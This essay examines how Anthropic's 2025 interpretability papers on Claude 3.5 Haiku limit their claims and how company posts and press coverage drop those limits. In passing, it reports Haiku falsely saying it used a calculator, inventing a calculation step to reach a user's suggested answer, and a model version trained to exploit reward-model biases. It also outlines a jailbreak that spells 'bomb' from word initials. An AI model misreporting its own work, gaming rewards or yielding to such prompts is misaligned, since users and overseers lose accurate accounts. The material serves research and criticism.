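# How interpretability papers limit their claims, and how press coverage drops the limits

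## What a single-prompt study of a model's internals can show

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained model turns its input into its output. A language model develops its procedures for answering a question or rhyming a couplet during training, without engineers writing them. Nobody can simply read these procedures off the finished model, so researchers try to recover them by experiment. Much of their work consists of case studies, each describing a mechanism found in one model on one prompt or a handful. News coverage often turns such findings into statements about how AI works in general. Whether the evidence supports those statements depends on what a study of one prompt can establish.

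The best-known recent examples of single-prompt studies are two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation step by step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies that method to one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in case studies that include arithmetic, poetry and medical diagnosis.

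### Features and the replacement model

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special character. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. They alternate with multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which use many artificial neurons to process the information at each position. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

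A typical neuron in a model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers looking for a mechanism therefore study features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that they can match to a concept, such as "Texas" or "about to name a capital city".

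To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs. It also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Replacing the MLP layers with this network gives a replacement model, an approximation of the original that is easier to interpret.

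The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When they study a particular prompt, they copy the original's attention patterns into the replacement model and add error terms, which contain the remaining difference between the two models and which nobody can interpret. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently. The researchers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

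### A graph for one prompt, and a test

From the corrected model the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt, and of how they influenced each other. An arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection between the two, given this prompt's attention patterns. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Since the activity and the attention patterns both vary with the text, a new prompt needs a new graph. A review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations makes the point with a sum. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general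 algorithms: a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, but the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group related features under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

At this stage the researchers have a hypothesis that, strictly speaking, is about the replacement model. To test it on the original model, they use an intervention, an experiment that changes a model's internal activity and observes the effect. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether other features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured any of these effects. Some of the agreement is guaranteed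 because their procedure forces certain effects in the earlier layers to match the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The introductory example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both methods produce the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used.

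Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, features for the word "capital" fed into a "say a capital" group, and both the Texas features and that group fed into features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, in the form of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features. Activity in the Texas features fell while the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

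In the most telling test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, since the prompt still contained "Dallas" and no mention of California. The state features must feed a step that looks up the capital of whichever state they represent. Swapping in features for other places also worked, although places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

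### Existence and prevalence

The Dallas experiment establishes an existence claim, a claim that something happens at least once under stated conditions. On this prompt, an internal representation of Texas helped to produce Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs". A prevalence claim is about how often something happens in a defined set of cases, such as the share of all questions about capitals for which the model takes the intermediate step.

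Suppose the set contains *N* prompts and the model uses the mechanism on *k* of them. One good experiment proves that the mechanism exists, meaning *k* is at least 1, but leaves its prevalence, *k*/*N*, anywhere between 1/*N* and 1. If the prompt had been drawn at random, the result would suggest that the mechanism is not extremely rare, but Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples because the method had found something interesting in them. They also cite earlier work that found two-step recall in language models on some questions but not on others, so a mechanism seen once may not be the normal one. They nevertheless write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate steps, a claim about frequency for which the Dallas case provides no count.

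Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) later tested more questions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 100 like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and gave them to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used another language model to sort the features in each graph into labelled groups, which produced a group for the middle step in 97 cases. The researchers inspected the other three by hand and found suitable features in two of them. Suppressing the middle-step group made the right answer less probable, and amplifying it made the right answer more probable, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

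The figure of 99 out of 100 covers only simple questions about capitals in Gemma-2-2B. It measures how often the middle step is present, not how much of the answer depends on it. The joint review had already found that shortcut paths operated alongside the two-step path on a Dallas prompt in the same model.

A second replication used different tools as well as a different model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, without a trained dictionary of features. From 257 neurons with a large influence, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched the categories from Haiku. Interventions on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. They then adjusted a single "say a capital" neuron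 on 50 such questions, which flipped the answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases. That result covers only the one neuron, since the six groups come from the Dallas prompt alone.

These replications make it much less likely that the Haiku result was an accident of one model or one tool, but Haiku's own rate is still unknown.

### The scope of a claim

A claim's scope consists of the model and inputs it covers, how often it holds, how strong the evidence is, and how much of the model's computation the study examined. A claim can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another, so it helps to consider each separately.

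The Dallas example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives its retirement date as 19 February 2026, and the company's current models include Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed whether the same mechanisms appear in other models as an open question. A claim about what "AI" or even "Claude" does today therefore needs evidence that the paper could not have contained.

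The inputs were a single sentence about Dallas and a few variants with other places. The paper gives no frequency for the two-step route.

The evidence on that one sentence is strong because the swap changed the original model's answer in a way that the two-step account predicted and the memorisation account did not. A graph alone would have been weaker evidence. The finer details of a graph are less certain. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

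The method shows only part of the model's computation. The error terms are opaque, pruning discards part of the graph, and the method takes attention patterns as given without explaining them. This last gap can leave out the entire reason for an answer. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option marked B but didn't show why the model chose 1945 over 1776. In the Dallas case, enough of the computation was visible to identify one route to the answer, but not enough to rule out others.

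### Why researchers begin with single cases

Although one prompt reveals little about frequency, researchers start there partly because the analysis is slow. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that understanding one graph takes one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests, so 100 questions would have taken 100 to 200 hours of reading. This reason is now weaker. The procedure that Patel and colleagues used costs around five cents for each heavily pruned graph, or about five dollars for 100, although they report that its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic.

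A better reason for case studies is that researchers have to know what to count before they can count it. Lindsey and colleagues defend them this way because they wanted a tool that could find mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. They compare it to a microscope, which is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible, and think qualitative investigations are the best way to judge their method too. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn had made the argument more fully a year earlier in Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They point out that biologists discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. They also distrust early numbers. In one of their team's own projects, the summary statistics looked promising, and the team learned they were misleading only after looking at the features themselves.

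Their favourite example is Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. They argue that the cells were real even if Hooke had also looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and left those out of his report. This seems right, but Hooke's picture would show only that cells exist, not how many kinds of tissue have them.

The comparison is also imperfect because Hooke's lens showed the specimen itself, whereas an attribution graph depicts a replacement model that researchers built to resemble the model they are studying. Olah and Jermyn accept striking structure as evidence only where it cannot have come from the instrument or some other source, and they concede that qualitative researchers fool themselves very easily. Structure in an attribution graph could plausibly have come from the instrument, so the answer "Sacramento", which Claude 3.5 Haiku itself gave,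 is stronger evidence than the diagram that led the researchers to try the swap.

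## How authors mark the limits of their claims

Readers who have not seen an experiment depend on the authors' wording to know how far the result extends. Authors usually mark the limit with a hedge, a word or phrase that limits a claim's scope or certainty. Removing the hedge often leaves a generic sentence, a general statement with no word for how many or how often. "In this example, Claude works out the state first" reports one observation, but without "in this example" it sounds like a description of what Claude usually does. The paper by Lindsey and colleagues contains both kinds of sentences, sometimes about the same finding.

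### Five kinds of hedge

The hedges in the paper limit five different things.

| What the hedge limits | Wording | What it refers to | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | "in this example" | two-step reasoning about Dallas | main text of the case study |
| Frequency | "sometimes" | how often the method reveals a model's reasoning | introduction and discussion |
| Certainty | "suggests", "consistent with" | what a graph seems to show | main text of the case studies |
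| The method's reach | "can't rule out" | computation that the graph may have missed | brackets in the main text |
| Selection | "a biased sample" | the choice of case studies | note on limits in the introduction |

A phrase like "in this example" limits a claim to one input without otherwise weakening it. That suits the Dallas result, where swapping Texas for California changed the model's answer. The researchers state limits more emphatically where someone might act on a result. In one case study, Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became a question about decreased appetite. They call this "only a single, brief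 case study", describe the symptoms as textbook, and warn against trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Words like "sometimes" and "often" can describe either the method or the model. Lindsey and colleagues write that they can "sometimes" audit a model's internal reasoning, meaning that their method works some of the time. Applying that "sometimes" to Claude would mistake a limit on the method for a fact about the model. They also write that Haiku "often" activates features for a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. Here "often" describes the model's behaviour, and a footnote gives the figure as about half of the poems they investigated.

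Researchers mostly hedge their claims according to the strength of their evidence. One case study examines a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The model, Haiku, spelled out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and began to comply before it refused. The researchers write that a comparison of graphs "suggests the hypothesis" that the model had not yet connected the word with a request for instructions. They then switched on a feature for bomb-making at that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the same response, and report that this "can cause the model to refuse the request immediately". The second claim is worded more firmly because it rests on an intervention rather than a reading of the graphs.

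Researchers can be sure of what they saw and still have missed something, so they also state limits on what their method can detect. In one case, Haiku could not calculate a cosine directly and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing, but say they "can't rule out" computation hidden from their method. The method can also underestimate how often a model reuses a mechanism on different prompts. The researchers test for reuse by looking for the same features in each prompt's graph, but different features may do the same job, so they call the reuse they detect "only a lower bound".

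The researchers admit that their case studies are "a biased sample", and explain in a footnote that they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. This guards against testing many cases and publishing only those that pass, but not against the bias towards prompts with readable graphs, which had already affected their choice of cases. In the limitations section, after all the case studies, they add that in many other cases they could not find a satisfactory description of the mechanism.

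### Useful insight on a quarter of the prompts

The phrase about bias is part of a longer statement of limits at the end of the introduction. Lindsey and colleagues report there that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find the share hard to quantify precisely. The examples they highlight are all successes. They say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their diagrams simplify the graphs further in subjective ways.

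The paper calls its case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond these examples but "cannot guarantee it". This clear statement of scope appears in the main text.

The quarter is the method's success rate, so it does not directly measure how often the model uses any particular mechanism, but it does make that frequency harder to estimate. Suppose researchers try 100 questions about capitals, can read 25 of the graphs, and find the two-step route in 20 of those. The route appears in 80% of the readable graphs, but its share of all 100 questions could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 75 unreadable cases used it, to 95%, if all of them did.

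The readable graphs would narrow that range only if they resembled the others, and they probably don't. A short chain of clearly labelled steps should be easier to recognise than many small influences, so the method may succeed most often where the mechanism is simple. One of the other medical prompts produced a more complex graph. It describes a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. The researchers think this is an excellent question because chest pain helps distinguish two of the possible diagnoses, but they could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the diagnoses at all.

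### Hedges that disappear within the paper

Ten short summaries of the case studies come before the statement of limits. Lindsey and colleagues hedge several of them. They call the Dallas question "a simple example", and in the summary on refusals they "find evidence" for their account. In other summaries they generalize without qualification. For poetry, they write that "the model plans its outputs ahead of time" and that it identifies possible rhymes before beginning "each line", which is stronger than the "often" they use in the case study.

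The summary on hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, omits a different kind of limit. It describes mechanisms in the model that "determine whether it elects to answer a factual question" or admit ignorance. In the case study, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it could not find such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The graphs suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them.

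Some tests supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the features for known answers in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. But switching on the features for unknown names in the Jordan prompt did not make it refuse, and the interesting effects generally required very strong interventions. They infer that the features and connections they found "capture only a part of the story". That is a sensible reading of mixed results, but it doesn't fit well with the word "determine".

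The claim that Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate steps comes directly after the summaries. The medical cases, like the Dallas case, include an unstated step, but they come from the same selected successes. Earlier work that did not always find two-step recall appears only much later, in the section on related work, where the researchers call it consistent with their results. The two passages are compatible because "routinely" doesn't mean "always", but a reader who stops at the introduction will not learn that the two-step route is sometimes missing.

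In the discussion, Lindsey and colleagues also extend their claim from one model to models in general. They describe two examples of Haiku working backwards from a goal. In one, a planned rhyme influenced the words leading up to it. In the other, the model invented an intermediate step in a calculation to reach the answer a user had suggested. They conclude that models "think ahead" to their goals, and that these goals shape what the models write. They don't mention there that the evidence comes from two prompts and one model, so someone who reads only the conclusion would miss both limits, though an attentive reader can infer them from the preceding sentences.

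Strong wording is reasonable where a count supports it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They found a feature for these biases and checked it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when the text was formatted as a conversation with the assistant, but on only one without that format. They write that the model is "thinking" about the biases "all the time" when it acts as the assistant. One may object to "thinking", but the count supports "all the time", whereas no count supports "routinely".

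Leaving some sentences unhedged is defensible, because the researchers state their limits prominently and a paper with a hedge in every sentence would be tiresome to read. But readers who don't start at the beginning may miss those limits. Lindsey and colleagues tell readers that they can take the case studies "in any order", and someone who goes straight to the poetry section or the discussion may never see the statement about a quarter of the prompts. The position of a hedge also affects quotation, because anyone who copies a sentence containing "in this example" will probably copy the hedge with it, whereas a limit in a footnote or a separate section takes extra effort to include.

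### An audit of 50 papers

Other papers also make claims that are stronger than their evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. To support their argument, they ran a pilot audit of 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They compared the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of the method, using a three-rung scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

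Their example is a model that refuses some requests. The lowest rung is association, where a pattern of activity inside the model predicts whether it will refuse. The middle rung is intervention, where changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is counterfactual, where a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence from a lower rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one. A pattern may predict refusal only because something earlier in the model causes both. A successful intervention doesn't prove that the researchers have found the only route to a refusal, and the audit also places claims of uniqueness or necessity on the top rung.

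Each claim received two scores. The method's rung depends on the experiment. Training a classifier to read a concept off the model's activity counts as association, switching off or replacing part of that activity counts as intervention, and a test of whether a component is necessary counts as counterfactual. The claim's rung depends on the wording. "Predicts" belongs to the lowest rung and "mediates" to the middle one, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" belong to the top. The difference between the scores is the gap:

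gap = max(0, claim's rung − method's rung)

If researchers train a classifier and then write that the model "encodes" a concept, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap above zero. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Joshi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%, calculated by resampling whole papers because claims from the same paper are not independent. The average rate was highest, at 64%, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the kind of research that includes the Dallas study. It was lowest, at 35%, in seven papers on applied systems, whose authors tend to report how well a tool performs rather than what the model does internally.

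The problem affected 53.3% of claims in abstracts, where authors have little room for qualifications, and 52.9% of claims elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that lack of space makes no difference, because just 51 claims came from outside the abstracts and the audit could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. A check of 43 claims against the original papers also found errors in 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared.

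The annotators' notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. This is probably an undercount. Joshi and colleagues deliberately gave no credit for hedges, and scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader could take from the words. They also had no separate mark for a limit stated elsewhere in a paper, so authors who write "the circuit" in the abstract and concede in the discussion that other circuits may exist get the same score as authors who concede nothing.

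A more serious weakness is that language models did the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims separately. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, with Opus 4.5 at 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models reached 0.66 for the method's rung but only 0.56 for the claim's rung, below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.6. Even agreement would not prove the scores right, because the models learned from much the same literature and may repeat its habits.

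The result also depends on how literally one takes a few common words. Many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean that the information is readable from the model's activity, and "the circuit" may mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose wording exceeded their evidence only because of such conventions, the overall rate fell to 47%. Their checklist for authors lists "encodes" under association, two rungs below its place in the audit. They conclude that between 47% and 54% of claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. This range looks too narrow, since changing the annotator moved the figure much further.

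Joshi and colleagues insist that the rate is no reason to distrust the findings themselves. In one paper they describe, the authors said they had "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. The word "fully" went beyond what the method could show, but several groups have since replicated the result.

The audit is less useful for judging how often a mechanism occurs, because its three rungs rank causal strength, not frequency. In the Dallas case, the claim that Haiku "performs" two-step reasoning would probably have a gap of one, because "performs" is a top-rung verb and replacing Texas with California is an intervention. Adding "in this example" or "routinely" to the claim would not change that score.

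## Where the limits drop out between the paper and the headline

Most people who heard about the March 2025 results learned of them from a news article, a headline or a later retelling, and few will have read the paper by Lindsey and colleagues. Before the findings reached the articles, they passed through interviews with the researchers and a company post, the announcement that a laboratory publishes for general readers alongside a paper. A limit can disappear at any of these stages.

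Anthropic published the post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), on the same day as the paper. The technology publication VentureBeat ran an article that day that included an interview with Joshua Batson, the paper's corresponding author. Kahn (2025) also quoted Batson in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*. Perrigo quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, in the *TIME* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

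### What the company post left out

Anthropic gives one paragraph of the post to the limits of the research. The company writes that the method captures only "a fraction of the total computation", even on short prompts. It also says that some of the mechanisms the method reveals may be artefacts of the tools, and that people need a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. These are fair summaries of limits in the paper. The post describes the hours of work more modestly than the paper, in which Lindsey and colleagues mention their one to two hours per graph as an advantage because starting a research project from scratch takes far longer.

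The post leaves out the rest of the paper's statement of limits, including that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts, that the published cases are successes, and that the researchers cannot guarantee similar mechanisms elsewhere. Anthropic describes "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors", whereas the paper refers to "a biased sample".

This is true in a weak sense of "representative". A rhyming couplet can represent planning just by being an example of it, typical or not, and Anthropic may have meant only that. But a general reader will probably take the word to mean "typical", and nothing else in the post corrects that impression. Anthropic does acknowledge some selection by offering a tour of "some of the most striking" findings, but it does not tell readers that the findings came from the minority of prompts on which the method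 worked. It had room to do so, since the post runs to well over 2,000 words and includes a recruitment notice.

The table follows six limits from the paper into the post and three articles.

| Limit | Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic | VentureBeat | Kahn | Perrigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight on about a quarter of prompts | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Selected successes | Yes, "a biased sample" | No, "representative" tasks | No | No | No |
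| Existence proofs | Yes | No, but "sometimes" or "on occasion" for some findings | No, but Batson refers to "this example" | No, but planning only on "certain kinds of tasks" | No |
| One model | Yes, "a particular model" | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then "Claude" | Version named only in a quotation from the paper | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then "probably most other LLMs" | "Claude", no version |
| A fraction of the computation seen | Yes, "a small fraction" | Yes, "a fraction" | Yes, in the post's words | Yes, "only an approximation" | Yes, in the post's words |
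| Hours of human work | "1–2 hours", as an advantage | "a few hours", as a limit | "labor-intensive" | "several hours" | Yes, in the post's words |

Two more articles fit the same pattern: *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, from the AI news site The Decoder, and *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, from IBM's online magazine. All five articles say in some form that the researchers see only part of what happens inside the model, but none mentions the one-quarter figure or how the researchers selected their cases. Five articles about one announcement cannot show how often this happens in science news.

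The writers kept the limits on how much the researchers saw in each case, but dropped the limits on how the researchers had arrived at those cases and how many attempts had failed. The dropped limits mostly concern frequency and selection, but one of them, the success rate of a quarter, is also a limit on the method.

One plausible reason for leaving out the success rate is that an incomplete view fits better into a story about progress. In the post, the sentence about hours of work leads straight into what Anthropic will need to improve. A success rate of a quarter would make readers wonder how far the findings extend. The texts don't show anyone's motives, though, and the omission may have been a matter of habit.

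An article can quote a limit and still contradict it. Perrigo quotes the post on the fraction of the computation, but earlier in the article he describes researchers watching neurons, features and circuits "in perfect HD". This is partly true, because researchers can record every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But the features and circuits come from the replacement model, and the picture they give has large gaps.

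### Four ways to broaden a claim

Writers rarely invent claims in these texts. More often they slightly change an accurate sentence, and four kinds of change account for most of the difference between a paper and its coverage.

Writers sometimes drop a limit by deleting the word for how often something happens. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "often activates features" for possible rhymes before it writes a line, but Anthropic's post has "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". Anthropic was not avoiding such words in general, since it used "sometimes" and "on occasion" for the findings just before and after that one. Writers can also replace the word. According to the post, Claude "sometimes works backwards" when it gets a hint about the answer, but The Decoder reports that with a flawed hint it "often generates a coherent explanation that is logically incorrect".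 Coverage can also restore a word the post left out, as when IBM writes that Claude "often picks rhyming words in advance", with the same "often" as the paper.

When coverage widens the subject of a claim, it extends the result to models that nobody tested. "We look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku", Anthropic writes in the post. Kahn names the same model, but then credits the researchers with resolving questions about "how Claude, and probably most other LLMs [large language models], work". The word "probably" marks this as a guess, and it was a reasonable one. Researchers have since found the two-step route from Dallas to Austin in models from Google and Meta, but that is only one mechanism in two more models, and the evidence did not exist in March 2025. In *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, published in the magazine *Campus Technology*, Waters (2025)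 widened the subject further to AI in general, writing of what emerges "when AI 'thinks.'"

A writer can also strengthen the verb, as happened with the research on hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues "find some evidence" that Haiku made something up in one instance because it recognised a researcher's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of that person's papers. In the post, such misfires "can occur" when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. VentureBeat then reported that the research "explains why language models hallucinate", which turned some evidence about one of Haiku's answers into an explanation of hallucination in language models generally.

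Anthropic's post had already made that account look tidier than it was. Anthropic reports that the researchers changed the model's internal activity and made it claim "quite consistently" that the unknown Michael Batkin plays chess. It leaves out the reverse experiment on Michael Jordan, which did not work. A reader who knew both results would be less ready to believe that anyone had explained hallucination.

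The remaining change presents a result about one example as a general ability. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues offer evidence that "in this example, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally". VentureBeat writes that the researchers found "that Claude performs genuine multi-step reasoning", which keeps "genuine" but drops "in this example". In its post, Anthropic leaves out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and writes that the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". That wording goes further than dropping a hedge, because it rules out the shortcut, which is one of the two routes in the graph.

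### What researchers say in interviews

Reporters often ask researchers what a result means beyond the experiment, and the answers can be broader than anything in the paper. When VentureBeat asked about planning, Batson replied, "This is probably happening all over the place." In the paper, the researchers only suspected this and admitted they could not guarantee it, but Batson called it probable and left out that admission.

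After the "all over the place" remark, Batson added that even before the research he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts, and that "this example" was the most compelling evidence so far. So the remark was partly an opinion he already held, and the new evidence for it was a single case. His answer was reasonable, and VentureBeat was right to print all of it, but a later writer who quotes only the first sentence will present his expectation as a result.

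The answer also seems to conflict with the surprise described in the post, where Anthropic writes that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". Both accounts can be true if the researchers expected planning in general but not in rhymes. Even so, they give readers different ideas of how much the poem should change anyone's mind, because one more instance of planning is less surprising to someone who already thought it was common than to a team that expected the opposite.

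Spoken remarks can also leave out limits on the method. Kahn quotes Batson as saying that the technique lets researchers "trace the entire reasoning process through the layers of the network". Batson may have meant only that they can follow a path from the first layer to the last, whereas earlier techniques looked at one part at a time. But taken literally, the remark conflicts with the post's "fraction of the total computation". Kahn restores the limits in the next paragraph, explaining that the method only approximates the model, may miss neurons with a subtle but critical role, and does not capture how attention shifts.

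Outside experts can widen a claim too. IBM interviewed one of its own scientists, Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who said of the internal reasoning structures in Claude, "We’ve observed similar behavior in our own models." She may well be right, but her remark looks like a replication to a reader, and the article gives no experiment or figure for the IBM models.

### Headlines and retellings

Most headlines on this research, including those on the articles by Kahn, Perrigo, Waters and IBM, are about the tool and make no claim about how models behave. The one in *TIME* also includes the qualifier "could". These headlines may oversell the method, but they don't drop the papers' limits on claims about planning or language, because they mention neither.

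The Decoder put a finding in its headline and kept two of its limits, the name Claude and the phrase "when generating poetry". This makes the headline narrower than the corresponding sentence in Anthropic's own post. VentureBeat used "AI" rather than Claude in its headline and wrote that it "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The word "sometimes" limits only the claim about lying. The claim about planning has no limit in the headline, although the article's second paragraph links the planning to writing poetry.

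Press articles that draw on other press articles are further from the evidence. PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI brain scanner to understand how LLMs work* takes a quotation from Batson from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Its full headline presents the research as revealing "the reason why chatbots are terrible at simple math". But the simple sum that Lindsey and colleagues traced was 36 + 59, and Haiku got it right. Their graph showed an unusual way of reaching a correct answer, and does not explain wrong ones.

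Press coverage can also broaden a claim by repeating it after the model it describes has been retired. In July 2026, The Decoder wrote in *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* that Anthropic "had already shown that Claude activates language-independent concepts". The recap omits the model version and the prompts. By then the company had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku and was selling other models under the name Claude, so the same wording now covered models that the 2025 study never examined.

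A new study prompted that article, and the study's reception suggests that the problem persists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal patterns that it can describe and control better than the rest of its processing. The post attributes this division to "modern language models like Claude" and compares it with the one between conscious access and unconscious processing in people. Bergmann's *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026) observes that supporters and critics often took the company to be claiming that its models are conscious, when it was drawing an analogy with one prominent theory of conscious thought.

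Even a short text can keep these limits. On the day the 2025 papers appeared, Willison (2025) summarised the work on languages in one sentence on his link blog. He wrote that "the same prompt in three different languages" uses similar circuits, "hinting at" some degree of generalization. He included the number of languages and the single prompt, and he chose a verb that suits the evidence.

### The authors, the company and the newsrooms

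The company seems most responsible for the omission of the quarter and the selection. Its post is the earliest text that leaves them out, and reporters clearly relied on it. Perrigo and VentureBeat both repeat word for word its sentence about the fraction of the computation. VentureBeat attributes the sentence to the researchers' "latest work", although the paper words the point differently.

The choice of examples also suggests that what Anthropic puts in a post largely determines what reporters cover. Anthropic left the medical case study out of the post, and none of the five articles mentions it. That omission was probably for the best, because the researchers warned strongly against relying on the result. If the post's paragraph on limits had included the one-quarter figure, at least one reporter would probably have quoted it.

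One cannot neatly separate the authors from the company, because the post names no author and uses "we" for the research team, including when it describes what the team expected to find in the poems. To their credit, Lindsey and colleagues stated their limits prominently in the paper. But they also wrote that Haiku "routinely" reasons in steps and that models "think ahead", and a journalist who repeats those sentences is reporting the paper accurately. Their share of the responsibility lies mainly in these sentences and in what they told reporters.

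The newsrooms could have recovered the missing limits, because the paper was public and the post links to it. At least two of them used material that isn't in the post. VentureBeat quotes a sentence from the paper's case study on written reasoning, which comes long after the statement of limits. Kahn discusses attention and names the type of network behind the replacement model, neither of which the post mentions. Both added details about the method but left out the success rate and the selection.

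Reporters also made mistakes that did not come from the paper or the post. Kahn quotes Batson on a calculation that left no trace inside the model, and tells readers that this happened with "an easier question" that the model could answer almost instantly. The question was actually the cosine that Haiku could not calculate directly. Kahn may have confused it with the sum 36 + 59, where the model also misdescribed its method. The article therefore turned a finding limited to hard problems into a claim about easy ones.

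Some of this is excusable because reporters have little time. Kahn's article went online at 1 p.m. New York time on the day Anthropic released two long technical papers. A reporter working that quickly has to rely on the post and the interview. An omission in the post therefore does more harm than the same omission in any single article, because every newsroom that relies on the post repeats it.

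## The claim that models think in a universal language

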